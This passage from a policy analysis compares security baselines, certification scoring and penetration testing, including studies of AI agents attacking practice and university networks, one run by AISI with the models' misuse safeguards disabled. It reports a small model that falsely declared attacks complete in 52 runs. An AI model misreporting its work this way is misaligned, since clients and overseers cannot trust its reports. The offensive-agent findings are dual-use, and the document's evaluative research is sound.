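The percentage reduction in claims is fairly robust. For the scheme to have had no effect, certified firms would need to have been more than twelve times safer than the others before they applied, which seems unlikely. The number of claims avoided, which is the figure needed to judge whether the fees are worth paying, is much less robust. It falls by more than half in the second row, although the percentage hardly changes. If certified firms also claimed for only half as large a share of their incidents as the others, the 84% reduction in the second row would become 68%.

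So the insurance data is decent evidence that certified firms make fewer claims, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference is due to the scheme. The government is not well placed to settle the question. It does not hold the number of payouts because the insurance is a commercial arrangement, according to an undated ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. The minister Narayan (2025) told Parliament in December that the government knows which organisations are certified but not whether they reported an incident in the past year. In the same answer, Narayan cited the 92% figure as grounds for confidence.

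St James's Place, a wealth management company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and its head of cyber security reported that incidents then fell by about 80%. This is consistent with the insurance data and is a better test in one respect, because the company asked every business instead of relying on keen volunteers. But the NCSC brochure describing the case gives no comparison with similar businesses over the same period, and the company may have made other improvements at the same time.

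A fairer comparison would not be hard to arrange. The government has paid for 554 small organisations in vulnerable sectors to get certified. If such a programme gets more applicants than it can fund, officials could choose among them by lottery and count incidents in the funded and unfunded groups.

### Which controls go with fewer incidents

A baseline can also be judged by whether it contains the right controls. In a 2019 study that the government often cites, Such and colleagues took 200 known software flaws and worked out which would affect typical small firms. Of the 137 that would, the Cyber Essentials controls fully dealt with 69% and partly dealt with another 29%. The 98.5% sometimes given as the scheme's effectiveness is the sum of the two.

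Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, object that this was a theoretical exercise. It assumed that firms install patches promptly and drew flaws at random, whereas attackers pick the small share that are worth their effort. Woods and Seymour instead reviewed 18 studies of real organisations facing real attackers, eleven from industry and seven from universities. They extracted 128 variables, grouped similar ones, and looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

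Attack surface management came first. An organisation's attack surface is everything an outsider can reach or exploit, and managing it means closing unneeded network ports, switching off risky services and simplifying systems. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that did not use such hardening techniques were 5.58 times as likely to make a claim as those that did. The study's next strongest control, tight management of privileged accounts, had a ratio of 2.92. Part of the attack surface reflects an organisation's size, though, and a firm cannot reduce that part without shrinking its business.

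Patching speed came second, and several studies with different data found it among the best predictors of claims. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with one unresolved critical flaw were 33% more likely to claim, and that those running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely.

Microsoft found that multifactor authentication cut the risk of account takeover by 99%, but in Marsh's study of whole organisations it had the smallest effect of the controls tested, with a ratio of 1.44. To explain the difference, Woods and Seymour suggest that organisations roll it out unevenly, so attackers find the accounts without it, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers.

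This ranking is fairly good news for Cyber Essentials, because three of its five control groups match the two best-supported measures. Firewalls and secure configuration both reduce the attack surface, and security update management is about patching speed. The review also includes a survey by Gandal and colleagues that comes closer to testing a whole baseline. Organisations with six easy controls, including prompt updates, strong passwords and two-factor authentication, reported attacks at a rate of 42%, compared with 80% for other organisations, a reduction of just under half. The survey covers a different set of controls and relies on self-reported attacks, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 92% figure, but it is a reason to expect that the effect is real but smaller.

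Few of the 18 studies could separate cause from correlation, and most measured what a scanner can detect from outside. Woods and Seymour acknowledge both problems. They declared no conflict of interest, but both have ties to the insurer Coalition, whose 2023 claims report is one of the 18 studies. Lawfare's *Daniel Woods* lists Woods as a lecturer at the University of Edinburgh and a security researcher at Coalition, and Coalition announced Seymour as its head of regulatory risk and policy in 2023. The ranking does not depend on Coalition alone, since Marsh and others found much the same. It also does not favour an expensive product, since closing ports and installing updates mostly takes staff time.

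Their policy conclusion is less favourable to baselines. They argue that how well an organisation runs a control matters more than whether it has one, so mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. They say governments should instead help organisations to patch well, and they cite CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws as one success. Their argument about controls is a serious problem for any questionnaire that records only whether a control exists. It is less of a problem for a rule that sets a measurable standard, such as patching within 14 days, and Cyber Essentials Plus has an assessor check some of the machines.

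The studies also don't fully support the conclusion about mandates, because they compared organisations with different practices and did not test the effect of making a practice compulsory. CISA's catalogue is a mixed example too, since long-overdue flaws declined faster where its deadlines were binding. Woods and Seymour have better support for their warning that a rule to patch everything wastes effort, since attackers use so few of the known flaws. The waste is probably minor for a small firm that can turn on automatic updates, but it may not be for a large one with old systems that break when updated.

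### Attackers with more skill

This evidence concerns only common attacks. The DSIT evaluation states that Cyber Essentials does not address advanced, targeted ones. Claims data from a free policy with a £25,000 limit, offered to firms with modest turnovers, can also reveal very little about attacks by foreign intelligence services.

The objection is right about what a certificate can prove but only partly right about what the controls do, because skilled attackers use easy routes when they find them. That observation was the original reason for the scheme, and the unpatched web server in the SILENTSHIELD exercise is another example. Basic controls seem to be less effective against a determined attacker but still useful. In a Google study that Woods and Seymour cite, login checks tied to a user's device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks.

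The more serious gap is in detection. Cyber Essentials includes malware protection, but none of its five groups requires an organisation to collect logs and check them for intruders. A certified organisation could therefore miss an intruder for months, as the federal agency did. Marsh's study ranked two kinds of monitoring third and fourth, behind hardening and the management of privileged accounts.

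AI is narrowing the difference between common and advanced attacks. CyberSmart's *NCRCG 2026 Q2 Report* (2026) summarises the NCSC's view that advanced models make it faster and cheaper to exploit weaknesses that used to demand more skill. The agency recommends raising baselines by reducing exposure to the internet, patching faster, and monitoring for intruders. The 14-day patching limit seems an obvious candidate for revision, since CISA's new directive gives American agencies three days to fix the worst flaws.

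## Pentagon contractors: comparable scores and legal penalties

Cyber Essentials is voluntary for most British firms, and a company that falls behind on patching after certification risks little more than losing its certificate. The US Department of War has tried stricter rules for its suppliers under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Suppliers must meet a longer baseline and report how far they meet it, and those who knowingly misreport face penalties under a fraud law. The department also planned to make tens of thousands of suppliers hire outside auditors, starting in November 2026, but it suspended that plan in July.

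### Three levels and a pause

The level a contract requires depends on the information the supplier will hold. Federal contract information is non-public material that the government provides or a contractor produces for it. Controlled unclassified information, such as technical drawings of a military part, is more sensitive. It isn't secret, but a law or policy requires or permits special handling.

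| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses under the original plan | Firms expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The firm itself, every year | 139,201 |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The firm itself, every three years | 4,000 |
| 2 | The same, for most contracts | 110 | An outside assessor, every three years | 76,598 |
| 3 | The same, in the most sensitive programmes | 24 more | Government assessors, every three years | 1,487 |

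The firm counts are the department's estimates from the rule that established the programme, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024). They total about 221,000 firms, roughly three-quarters of them small. At every level, a company official must also affirm each year that the firm still complies. The contract rule published the following September (Federal Register, 2025) also requires affirmations from subcontractors that handle the information.

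The department estimated that a small firm would spend about $6,000 a year on Level 1. Level 2 would cost it about $37,000 over three years if it assessed itself, or about $105,000 if it hired an assessor. These figures exclude the cost of implementing the Level 1 and 2 controls, because earlier contract clauses already required them. The estimated total across all firms was about $4 billion a year. According to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation* (2026), a White House deregulatory agenda of March 2025 put the rule's impact at $42.26 billion. Spending $4 billion a year for 20 years, with future costs discounted at 7%, comes to about the same amount, so the two figures appear to be the same estimate.

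The rule set out four phases over three years. Phase 1, which began on 10 November 2025, relied mainly on self-assessment, and Phase 2 was due to add outside assessments a year later. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended Phase 2 and gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme. For now, contracts can require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, which the department supplements with selected government-led checks.

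One reason was a shortage of assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reported that there were around 100 and cited experts who thought the programme needed thousands. If 76,598 firms each needed an assessment every three years, each of 100 assessors would have to complete about 255 a year, or five a week. *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (Lopez, 2026) reported that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, acknowledged there were too few for the November deadline.

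The department then asked industry for comments and got more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), which is unsurprising because these companies would have had to pay for the audits. By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). As of December 2026, the programme is still in Phase 1, as far as the public record shows.

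### How the score works

The 110 requirements at Level 2 come from NIST SP 800-171, a shorter standard related to SP 800-53 and written for organisations outside the government. The law firm McDermott's *CMMC Level 2* explains that contractors have scored themselves on the same scale since November 2020, five years before CMMC began appearing in contracts.

A firm starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it does not meet. Under the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, it loses five points for a gap that could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information, three if the gap's effect is specific and confined, and one if the effect is limited or indirect. Two requirements allow partial credit. A firm loses three points instead of five for using multifactor authentication only for remote and privileged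 users, and the same for encrypting the information with software that lacks the required federal validation.

Counting through the lists gives 44 requirements worth up to five points, 14 worth three and 51 worth one. The remaining requirement is a written security plan, which carries no points because an assessor cannot complete the assessment without it. The lowest possible score is therefore:

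110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = 110 − 313 = −203

Suppose a machine shop with 40 employees has a security plan and meets every requirement except these five.

| Requirement | What the assessor finds | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flaws in good time | Servers months behind on patches | 5 |
| Multifactor authentication | Remote and privileged users only | 3 |
| Encryption of protected information | In use, but not federally validated | 3 |
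| Give users only the access they need | Most staff can open every folder | 3 |
| Lock idle screens | Not set up | 1 |

The shop's score of 95 is above the 88 points needed for a conditional pass at Level 2, but it would not pass because three of its five gaps are too serious to postpone. A firm may postpone only minor gaps, and it must close them within 180 days. The shop could postpone the screen locks and the encryption validation, but it would have to fix the other three gaps first.

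A buyer comparing two suppliers at least knows that both answered the same 110 questions, scored with the same weights. If one scores 105 and the other −40, the second almost certainly has much more work to do. A buyer can also see whether a supplier has improved since its last assessment. These comparisons are harder to make with red-team reports by different teams with different briefs.

Small differences in score mean much less. A firm that fails only the requirements to correct flaws promptly and keep its malware protection up to date loses ten points and scores 100. So does a firm that misses ten one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors and locking idle screens, though most attackers would rather target the first firm. The total also cannot show how gaps combine, which was Pillitiere's complaint about severity scores. Officials set the weights by judging what a gap could lead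 to, and nobody appears to have fitted them to data on break-ins.

Two honest firms with identical equipment can also get different scores. An assessor counts a temporary deficiency as met if the firm has a plan for it and can show progress, but assessors can disagree about what counts as progress. Each firm decides which of its systems will hold the protected information, and the score covers only the systems in scope, so an accurate high score for a small, isolated part of a company may reveal nothing about the rest.

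### A score of 104 that should have been −142

The False Claims Act penalises anyone who knowingly makes false statements to obtain government money. The government can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so an official who signs without checking can be liable. The falsehood must also be material, meaning it could influence the decision to pay. Private individuals who know of a fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of the proceeds, which gives employees a strong reason to come forward.

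MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle such a case. According to the Justice Department's announcement, the company reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told the company that its true score was −142, meaning it had lost 252 of a possible 313 points. The company did not correct its entry in the Pentagon's database until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena. The department also alleged that MORSECORP had used an outside email host without making sure the host met federal security requirements. The whistleblower received $851,000.

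The score made this case unusually simple. Investigators could compare two numbers on one published scale to show that the statement was false, and use the date of the consultant's report to show that the company knew. They did not have to prove that anyone had stolen data, or that better security would have stopped a particular attacker. The first number may have been an honest mistake, since inexperienced staff can easily misread 110 requirements. The company's failure to correct it for eleven months after the consultant's report is much harder to explain as a mistake.

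The Justice Department announced several other cybersecurity settlements in 2025. They resolved allegations that no court had tested.

| Company | Month | Amount | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Net Federal Services and its parent, Centene | February | $11.25 million | Falsely certified compliance while running a military health plan |
| Raytheon and Nightwing | May | $8.4 million | Did defence work on an internal system without the required controls |
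| Illumina | July | $9.8 million | Sold agencies genetic sequencers with software flaws while claiming to meet security standards |
| Aero Turbine and its owner, Gallant Capital | July | $1.75 million | Lacked required controls and gave a foreign software firm access to protected files |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September | $875,000 | Reported a score of 98 for an environment that did not exist |
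| Swiss Automation | December | $421,000 | Failed to protect drawings of military parts adequately |

NIST's controls leave blanks for organisations to fill in, such as the deadline for fixing known flaws. In the Health Net case, the government alleged that the company had failed to scan for known flaws and fix them on the schedule in its own security plan. The government can therefore hold an organisation to a deadline it chose for itself, so a cautious lawyer might advise clients to choose a long one, such as 180 days.

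These cases are few compared with the 221,000 firms that the department expected CMMC to cover. Many began when an insider sued, and a small supplier with one IT employee may have no one willing to do that. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters most to larger companies, where several people know the true state of the network.

### Why a general promise is harder to enforce

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, had a much harder time with its case against SolarWinds. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in an update to the company's network management software, and thousands of customers installed the update in 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security.

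In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He ruled that the company's general assurances about its commitment to security, made in press releases, blog posts and podcasts, were puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. He also rejected the SEC's claims about how the company first disclosed the attack, and its argument that the legal duty to keep internal accounting controls covered cybersecurity. The main surviving claim concerned a security statement on the company's website that described strong password rules and strict limits on access to systems. The SEC had cited internal messages suggesting that neither description was true.

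The judge's distinction resembles the one between a control and an aspiration. A court can check whether a company enforced its password rule but has no obvious test for whether the company took security seriously.

No court decided whether the website statement was false. In November 2025 the SEC and the defendants jointly asked to end the case, and the dismissal prevents the SEC from bringing the same claims again. The SEC said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The dismissal is weak evidence about the law, since a new administration had changed the agency's priorities. The 2024 ruling is more informative, though still an imperfect comparison, because investors and government buyers rely on different statements and different statutes protect them.

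A government that wants to enforce security promises, including those from frontier developers, for whom Congress is considering separate penalties, should ask for specific ones. It is easier to prove that a firm broke a specific rule, but this is true even of rules that don't keep attackers out. MORSECORP would have been just as liable for misreporting useless controls, provided those controls mattered to the government's decision to pay.

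### Inflated scores and paid auditors

CMMC exists partly because contractors' own scores were unreliable. The Cyber AB, which accredits the programme's assessors, told the task force that self-assessment had already failed in the defence industry. PreVeil, which sells compliance software to contractors, also refers to inflated scores and cites the False Claims Act settlements as evidence. Both organisations have a commercial stake in CMMC. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, has less of one, and it called independent, in-person audits a fundamental necessity even though it would have to undergo them itself.

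Poireault (2026) reports in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that recently surveyed contractors doubt their self-assessed scores, even though those scores have reached a record high. Kovacs (2026) describes a similar gap in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, which covers surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, two companies that sell services to contractors.

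This weakens the claim about comparability more than the claim about enforceability. If only some firms exaggerate, a buyer who ranks them by score may reward the exaggerators. Legal penalties discourage lying but cannot correct an honest misreading, and they arrive years later. Outside audits are the obvious remedy, but the department has just suspended them. Enforcement therefore depends more than before on accurate self-scores, as NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* points out.

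Outside audits also have a weakness, because the contractor chooses and pays the assessor. An assessor known for failing contractors may lose customers. CMMC's rules bar assessors from judging a company they recently helped prepare, but the contractor still pays the assessor.

The best evidence on whether it matters how auditors are paid comes from pollution control. In 2013, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan described an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants normally hired their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limit, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of payment,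 and a security audit involves more judgment than a smokestack reading. Still, the design is not specific to pollution, and the Pentagon could assign CMMC assessors from a pool, pay them a fixed fee and recheck a sample of their assessments.

Like auditors, penetration testers usually work for the organisation they test. The client picks the firm, negotiates the scope and decides whether to hire it again, so replacing audits with tests would not remove the conflict of interest.

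There have also been allegations of outright fabrication. In December 2025 a federal grand jury indicted a former manager at a government contractor for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform used by the Army. Prosecutors say the manager claimed the platform met FedRAMP and Pentagon requirements when it did not, and told colleagues to hide its condition from outside assessors. In March 2026 an anonymous online post accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, of giving hundreds of customers false assurance, partly by drafting auditors' conclusions before the auditors had reviewed the evidence. Delve denied this and said independent auditors issue the final reports. Most of its customers were seeking commercial certificates, so the dispute does not directly concern CMMC.

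If the allegations are true, a compliance report can be worth very little, and a buyer may have no way to tell. A dishonest company could also forge a penetration test report or show testers a specially prepared system. Fabrication is therefore a reason to independently recheck some of the evidence from either method. Fabrication may be somewhat easier to expose in an audit report, because its claims are about particular machines and dates that a second auditor can check.

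### The bill for small suppliers

Objections to cost stopped Phase 2. In *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, Stone (2026) reports that suppliers told Reuters they were reconsidering defence work because compliance was costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars and they faced long waits for audits. PreVeil estimates that the assessment costs $30,000 to $50,000 and the consultants who prepare the documents cost another $40,000 to $70,000. The combined range of $70,000 to $120,000 includes the department's own estimate of $105,000.

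Much of the rest of the bill pays for the controls themselves. Suspending the audits does not remove that expense, because contracts still require suppliers to protect the information. Some firms may be paying it for the first time only because an auditor was coming. Their complaint about CMMC is partly about a rule they had previously been able to ignore. Arrington (2026), a former Pentagon chief information officer who helped create the programme, argues against loosening the standard now in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*.

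The objection still has force. The smallest British firms can get hands-on checks under Cyber Essentials Plus for £1,350, so whether baselines are cheap depends heavily on the baseline. Automated testing may even cost less than a CMMC audit. The National Security Agency's programme averaged eight hours of machine time per test, which seems very unlikely to cost close to $30,000. Such a test would not show whether staff were trained, visitors were escorted or the firm could respond to an incident, but it might well find an unpatched server that matters more than any of these.

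Jenner's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* notes that the task force has asked companies which of the 110 requirements meaningfully reduce risk. The scoring rule already gives a rough answer, since it marks 44 requirements as the ones that could do the most damage if missing. At small suppliers, outside assessors could check only those 44, and the company could assess itself on the other 66. That would cost less than a full audit and would still have caught a company that reported 104 when its score was −142, because a company can't score that low without missing many of the 44.

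## Ten professional testers on one university network

Two auditors who assess the same defence supplier work from the same 110 requirements, but penetration testers decide for themselves where to look, so their reports could differ much more. Direct comparisons are rare because few organisations would pay ten people to attack the same network. Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten professionals to attack one university network and published the results in December 2025 in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*.

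### The test and the scoring rule

The network belonged to the computer science department of a large research university. It had about 8,000 machines, and staff and students kept using it during the tests. The researchers, most of them at Stanford, recruited testers by word of mouth and through security communities and professional organisations. They chose ten after a questionnaire about training, certificates and previously published flaws. One of the ten ran a penetration testing company, and several had found serious flaws in software with more than 500,000 users. Each received a flat $2,000. The researchers asked for at least ten hours' work but elsewhere describe the engagements as lasting up to ten hours, so the ten-hour figure is approximate.

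The university already had a baseline. It scanned for flaws every month, set repair deadlines by severity, and required strict patching and a firewall on each machine. All ten testers still found at least one critical flaw that gave them administrator-level or similar access.

Each valid finding earned one to eight points for severity, plus points for complexity. These came from two ten-point ratings, one for how hard the flaw was to detect and one for how hard it was to exploit. A tester who exploited the flaw got both ratings in full. One who only confirmed that it existed got the detection rating minus a fifth of the exploitation rating. A critical flaw rated 3 on both scales was worth 8 + 3 + 3 = 14 points if exploited and 8 + 3 − 0.6 = 10.4 if only confirmed.

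| Tester | Valid findings | Severity points | Complexity points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| Best AI agent | 9 | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| Professional 7 | 3 | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |

The ranking depends heavily on the scoring rule. On severity alone, professional 4 would have come first and professional 1 fourth. Testers normally start with flaws that are easy to exploit, but Lin and colleagues rewarded difficulty because they wanted to measure skill. A client who mainly wanted the most dangerous flaws fixed might have preferred professional 4's report.

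### How little the reports overlapped

The professionals made between 3 and 13 valid findings each, for a total of 69 and an average of 6.9. Some of them found the same flaws, so the ten found only 49 distinct flaws together. The average report therefore contained about 14% of these. The two reports with the most findings contained 27% each, and the one with the fewest contained 6%.

Lin and colleagues say that most participants found the same two flaws, and that most of the others had only one or two finders each. The totals are consistent with this. Eight testers found one flaw and six found another, and these are probably the two they mean. Those two account for 14 of the 69 findings, which leaves 55 findings spread over 47 flaws. The simplest pattern that fits is 39 flaws with one finder each and eight with two.

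On that pattern, two testers picked at random would have shared about one finding. Ten people form 45 pairs. Of those, 28 shared one of the two popular flaws and 15 shared the other. Eight other flaws were each shared by one pair, which makes 51 shared findings among 45 pairs. On average, one tester would have found 14% of the 49 flaws, two would have found 26%, and five would have found 57%. The tenth would still have added about four new flaws. The network almost certainly had more than 49 flaws, so one tester's true share was probably below 14%.

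Suppose two departments had identical networks, and one hired professional 4 while the other hired professional 7. The first would receive a list of 13 flaws and the second a list of three. A university official comparing the lists would conclude that the first department was much less secure.

All ten testers got in, so the variation among them matters here mainly when someone uses a report as a repair list or a score. On a better-defended network, where only some testers succeed, it would also affect the verdict.

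The two popular flaws were also basic. One let outsiders control Windows machines without logging in. The other was apparently a manufacturer's default password on the hardware used to manage servers remotely. Common baselines forbid both, and an administrator with a complete inventory could check every such device. But this university had a baseline, and its network still had these flaws and outdated servers. The study is therefore evidence against relying on either method alone. It included no auditors, so it cannot show that ten auditors would have agreed with one another more than the testers did.

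### Which conditions exaggerated the differences

Most penetration tests last one or two weeks, but these testers had about ten hours of work within four days. With more time, each would probably have found more of the flaws that the others did. The network's size also reduced the overlap, because ten hours spread over 8,000 machines is 4.5 seconds per machine, and nobody could look closely at more than a small part. Ten people testing a single website would have had less room to find different flaws.

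They also worked alone, whereas a client who hires a firm may get a team that pools its findings. By the calculation above, three of these testers together would have found 37% of the 49 flaws. The university's staff also patched reported flaws, and any patch made before everyone had finished could have widened the differences between testers by removing a flaw that the remaining testers might have found too.

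Other conditions probably made the reports more alike than usual. The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Otherwise, they might have stopped some testers early and missed others, which would have lowered the number of findings but made the reports vary more. All ten testers also had the same instructions, target list and type of account, and real clients rarely coordinate to that extent.

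A normal engagement would probably find more than 14%. Ten testers are too few for a precise estimate, but even if the true share were three times as high, a single report would still omit more than half of what ten testers would find.

### Different scopes, different tests

Reports are even harder to compare when clients ask for different things. In a workshop reported in *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of how small and medium-sized Danish firms can show business customers that their software is secure, participants said that audit reports follow a fairly structured method, while penetration tests can be ad hoc in both what the testers examine and how. A customer therefore needs to know a test's objectives and approach to interpret the findings.

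Even an agreed scope leaves much for testers to interpret. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), a study of professional testers, reports that they usually cannot see how a system is built and have to guess what it is supposed to do. They ask the client as few questions as possible because they consider asking slow. If a website returns data that testers expected it to refuse, one may report a flaw and another may assume the data was meant to be public.

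Neither study measured how much scope changes the results. The closest measurement comes from an experiment with AI agents, programs that let a language model run commands and act on the output without a person directing each step. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten practice websites, each with one planted flaw based on a real incident. Three models from 2025 could each exploit nine of the ten flaws when the researchers assigned them one site at a time. When the researchers gave them the whole domain that hosted the sites, the models exploited fewer flaws, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. The flaws were the same in both conditions, so the wider scope alone made the sites look safer.

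Security research has a similar problem with comparisons. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, notes that careful studies disagree about which algorithm best detects intruders, and argues that this is most likely because researchers set up their evaluations differently. A regulator who wanted to compare penetration tests would need to standardize at least the scope, the time allowed, the testers' starting access and the way they count findings.

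### Whether AI agents give steadier results

An AI agent can attack the same network again with no memory of its first attempt, which a human tester cannot do. Researchers can therefore run the same test many times and measure how much the results vary. The results vary because a language model's next step is partly random.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI penetration testing tools, gives an upper limit on how often two runs can match. If an agent makes *L* decisions in a run, and each has at most a probability κ of coming out the same way twice, then the probability that two runs match throughout is at most κ to the power *L*. With 500 decisions and a 99% chance of repeating each one, the limit is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Different routes can still lead to the same findings, but two customers of one tool got different numbers of findings from repeated scans of unchanged code.

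In the largest test of consistency, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran four models 100 times each against a practice machine with three deliberately weak services. The table shows how often each model broke into all three.

| Model | Runs with full success, out of 100 | Main reason for the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | Gave up early or ran out of steps |
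| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | The provider's servers were overloaded |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | Ran out of steps or stopped too soon |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | Announced that it had finished too soon |

An outage cut short all 39 of Claude's failed runs, so that result is weak evidence about the model. The qwen result is more worrying for anyone buying a test. In 52 runs, the model declared the job complete when it had not tried or had failed to break into at least one service. A client who saw only one of those runs would have received an incomplete report that looked finished. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target. The models were small or old by late-2026 standards, and the target was much simpler than a company network, so the exact rates matter less than the finding that a single run can mislead.

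Results from repeated runs can also be pooled, like those from a team of people. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), researchers ran an AI code scanner ten times on identical input. Each run reported between 125 and 147 suspected flaws. Together the runs reported 243, of which 56 appeared every time and 55 only once. A single run contained between 51% and 60% of the total, and three runs contained 76% on average. The corresponding figures for the professionals in the Stanford-led study were 14% and 37%. The comparison is rough, because scanning code is a narrower task than attacking a network and some of the suspected flaws may not have been real, but it suggests that a few cheap repeat runs can remove much of the variation.

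Pooling results from several runs can add false reports, an effect that Conde, Mendes and colleagues measured in *From Controlled to the Wild* (May 2026). They tested nine combinations of agent and model on three practice applications with 108 known flaws, running each combination three times on each application. No combination found every flaw in a single run. Combining three runs of the agent Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly doubled the share of known flaws found and added few false reports. With another agent, PentAGI, using the same model, false reports accumulated so quickly that the pooled result scored worse than an average single run on a measure that favours accuracy. Their protocol therefore includes results from individual runs as well as pooled ones, and regular expert review of unmatched findings, because some apparent false alarms turn out to be real flaws missing from the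 list. Most of the team work for Ethiack, which sells automated testing, but they publish their code and list of flaws.

The newest models are much more consistent at breaking in. In May 2026, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on a small, undefended practice network called The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had compromised a better-protected network in every completed run, although nobody had planted a route. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, after an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth.

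An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt on the same network. An owner who relied on those consistent results would have been badly misled, because repeating a test removes luck, but a clean result still depends on the tester's ability.

Agents can also share a blind spot across many runs. Lin and colleagues entered two versions of their agent, ARTEMIS, and one came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Yet ARTEMIS missed the flaw that eight of the ten people found, because it struggled with graphical interfaces. It also found a weakness on an older server that every person missed. Wiz Research and Irregular describe a similar case from a real investigation. An agent spent an hour on a few partial leads it had been given, without success, while a person who started with a broader search found the cause in about five minutes. Newer models have probably overcome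 some of these limits, but running one agent 30 times is still no substitute for using testers with different strengths.

### What cheap tests do to the cost argument

Lin and colleagues compare an agent costing $18 an hour with a professional costing $60. The $18 agent was the weaker version of ARTEMIS, which placed seventh among all the people and agents. The version that placed second cost $59 an hour. The $60 corresponds to an average American tester's salary, but clients pay more because they also cover the firm's overheads and profit. The testers in the study earned about $200 an hour if they each worked ten hours.

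| Tester | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper ARTEMIS | $182 | 6 | $30 |
| Better ARTEMIS | $590 | 9 | $66 |
| Average professional, at $60 an hour | $600 | 6.9 | $87 |
| Average professional, at the study's fee | $2,000 | 6.9 | $290 |

The agents' costs leave out human labour. A researcher watched them at all times, ready to stop them, and somebody had to remove false and duplicate reports, which made up five of the cheaper agent's eleven. If a person earning $60 an hour had to watch that agent for all ten hours, its cost per valid finding would rise from $30 to about $130, more than a professional's at the same wage.

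Newer figures favour the machines more strongly:

- Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that Claude models could solve all of the hacking challenges in an earlier RAND study for less than $20 in total. Human participants with chatbots had almost never solved the harder ones.
- In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), AI tests of a deliberately vulnerable Windows network cost between $72 and $149. The researchers estimated that a junior tester would charge $1,200 to $2,400 for similar coverage.
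- The fastest successful run on AISI's protected network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, as Antipov (2026), in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов*, reported for the Russian site SecurityLab.

Fifty dollars is far less than the £320 that the smallest British firms pay for a basic Cyber Essentials certificate. Even 30 runs would cost $1,500, roughly what those firms pay for Cyber Essentials Plus. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that checking controls is cheaper than staging a break-in. The assumption holds better for the total bill, since someone still has to authorise the attack, make sure it does not disrupt the business, check the findings and fix the flaws. A firm with eight employees and no IT staff may also find a short list of required settings easier to act on than an agent's report. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, so an ordinary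 customer might not get the same performance.

Testing companies have been cautious about handing the work over to AI. Research by CREST, an industry body, found that 81% of firms offering tests modelled on real attackers used AI beyond the experimental stage but gave it limited autonomy (reported in Pogorelec, 2026, *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*).

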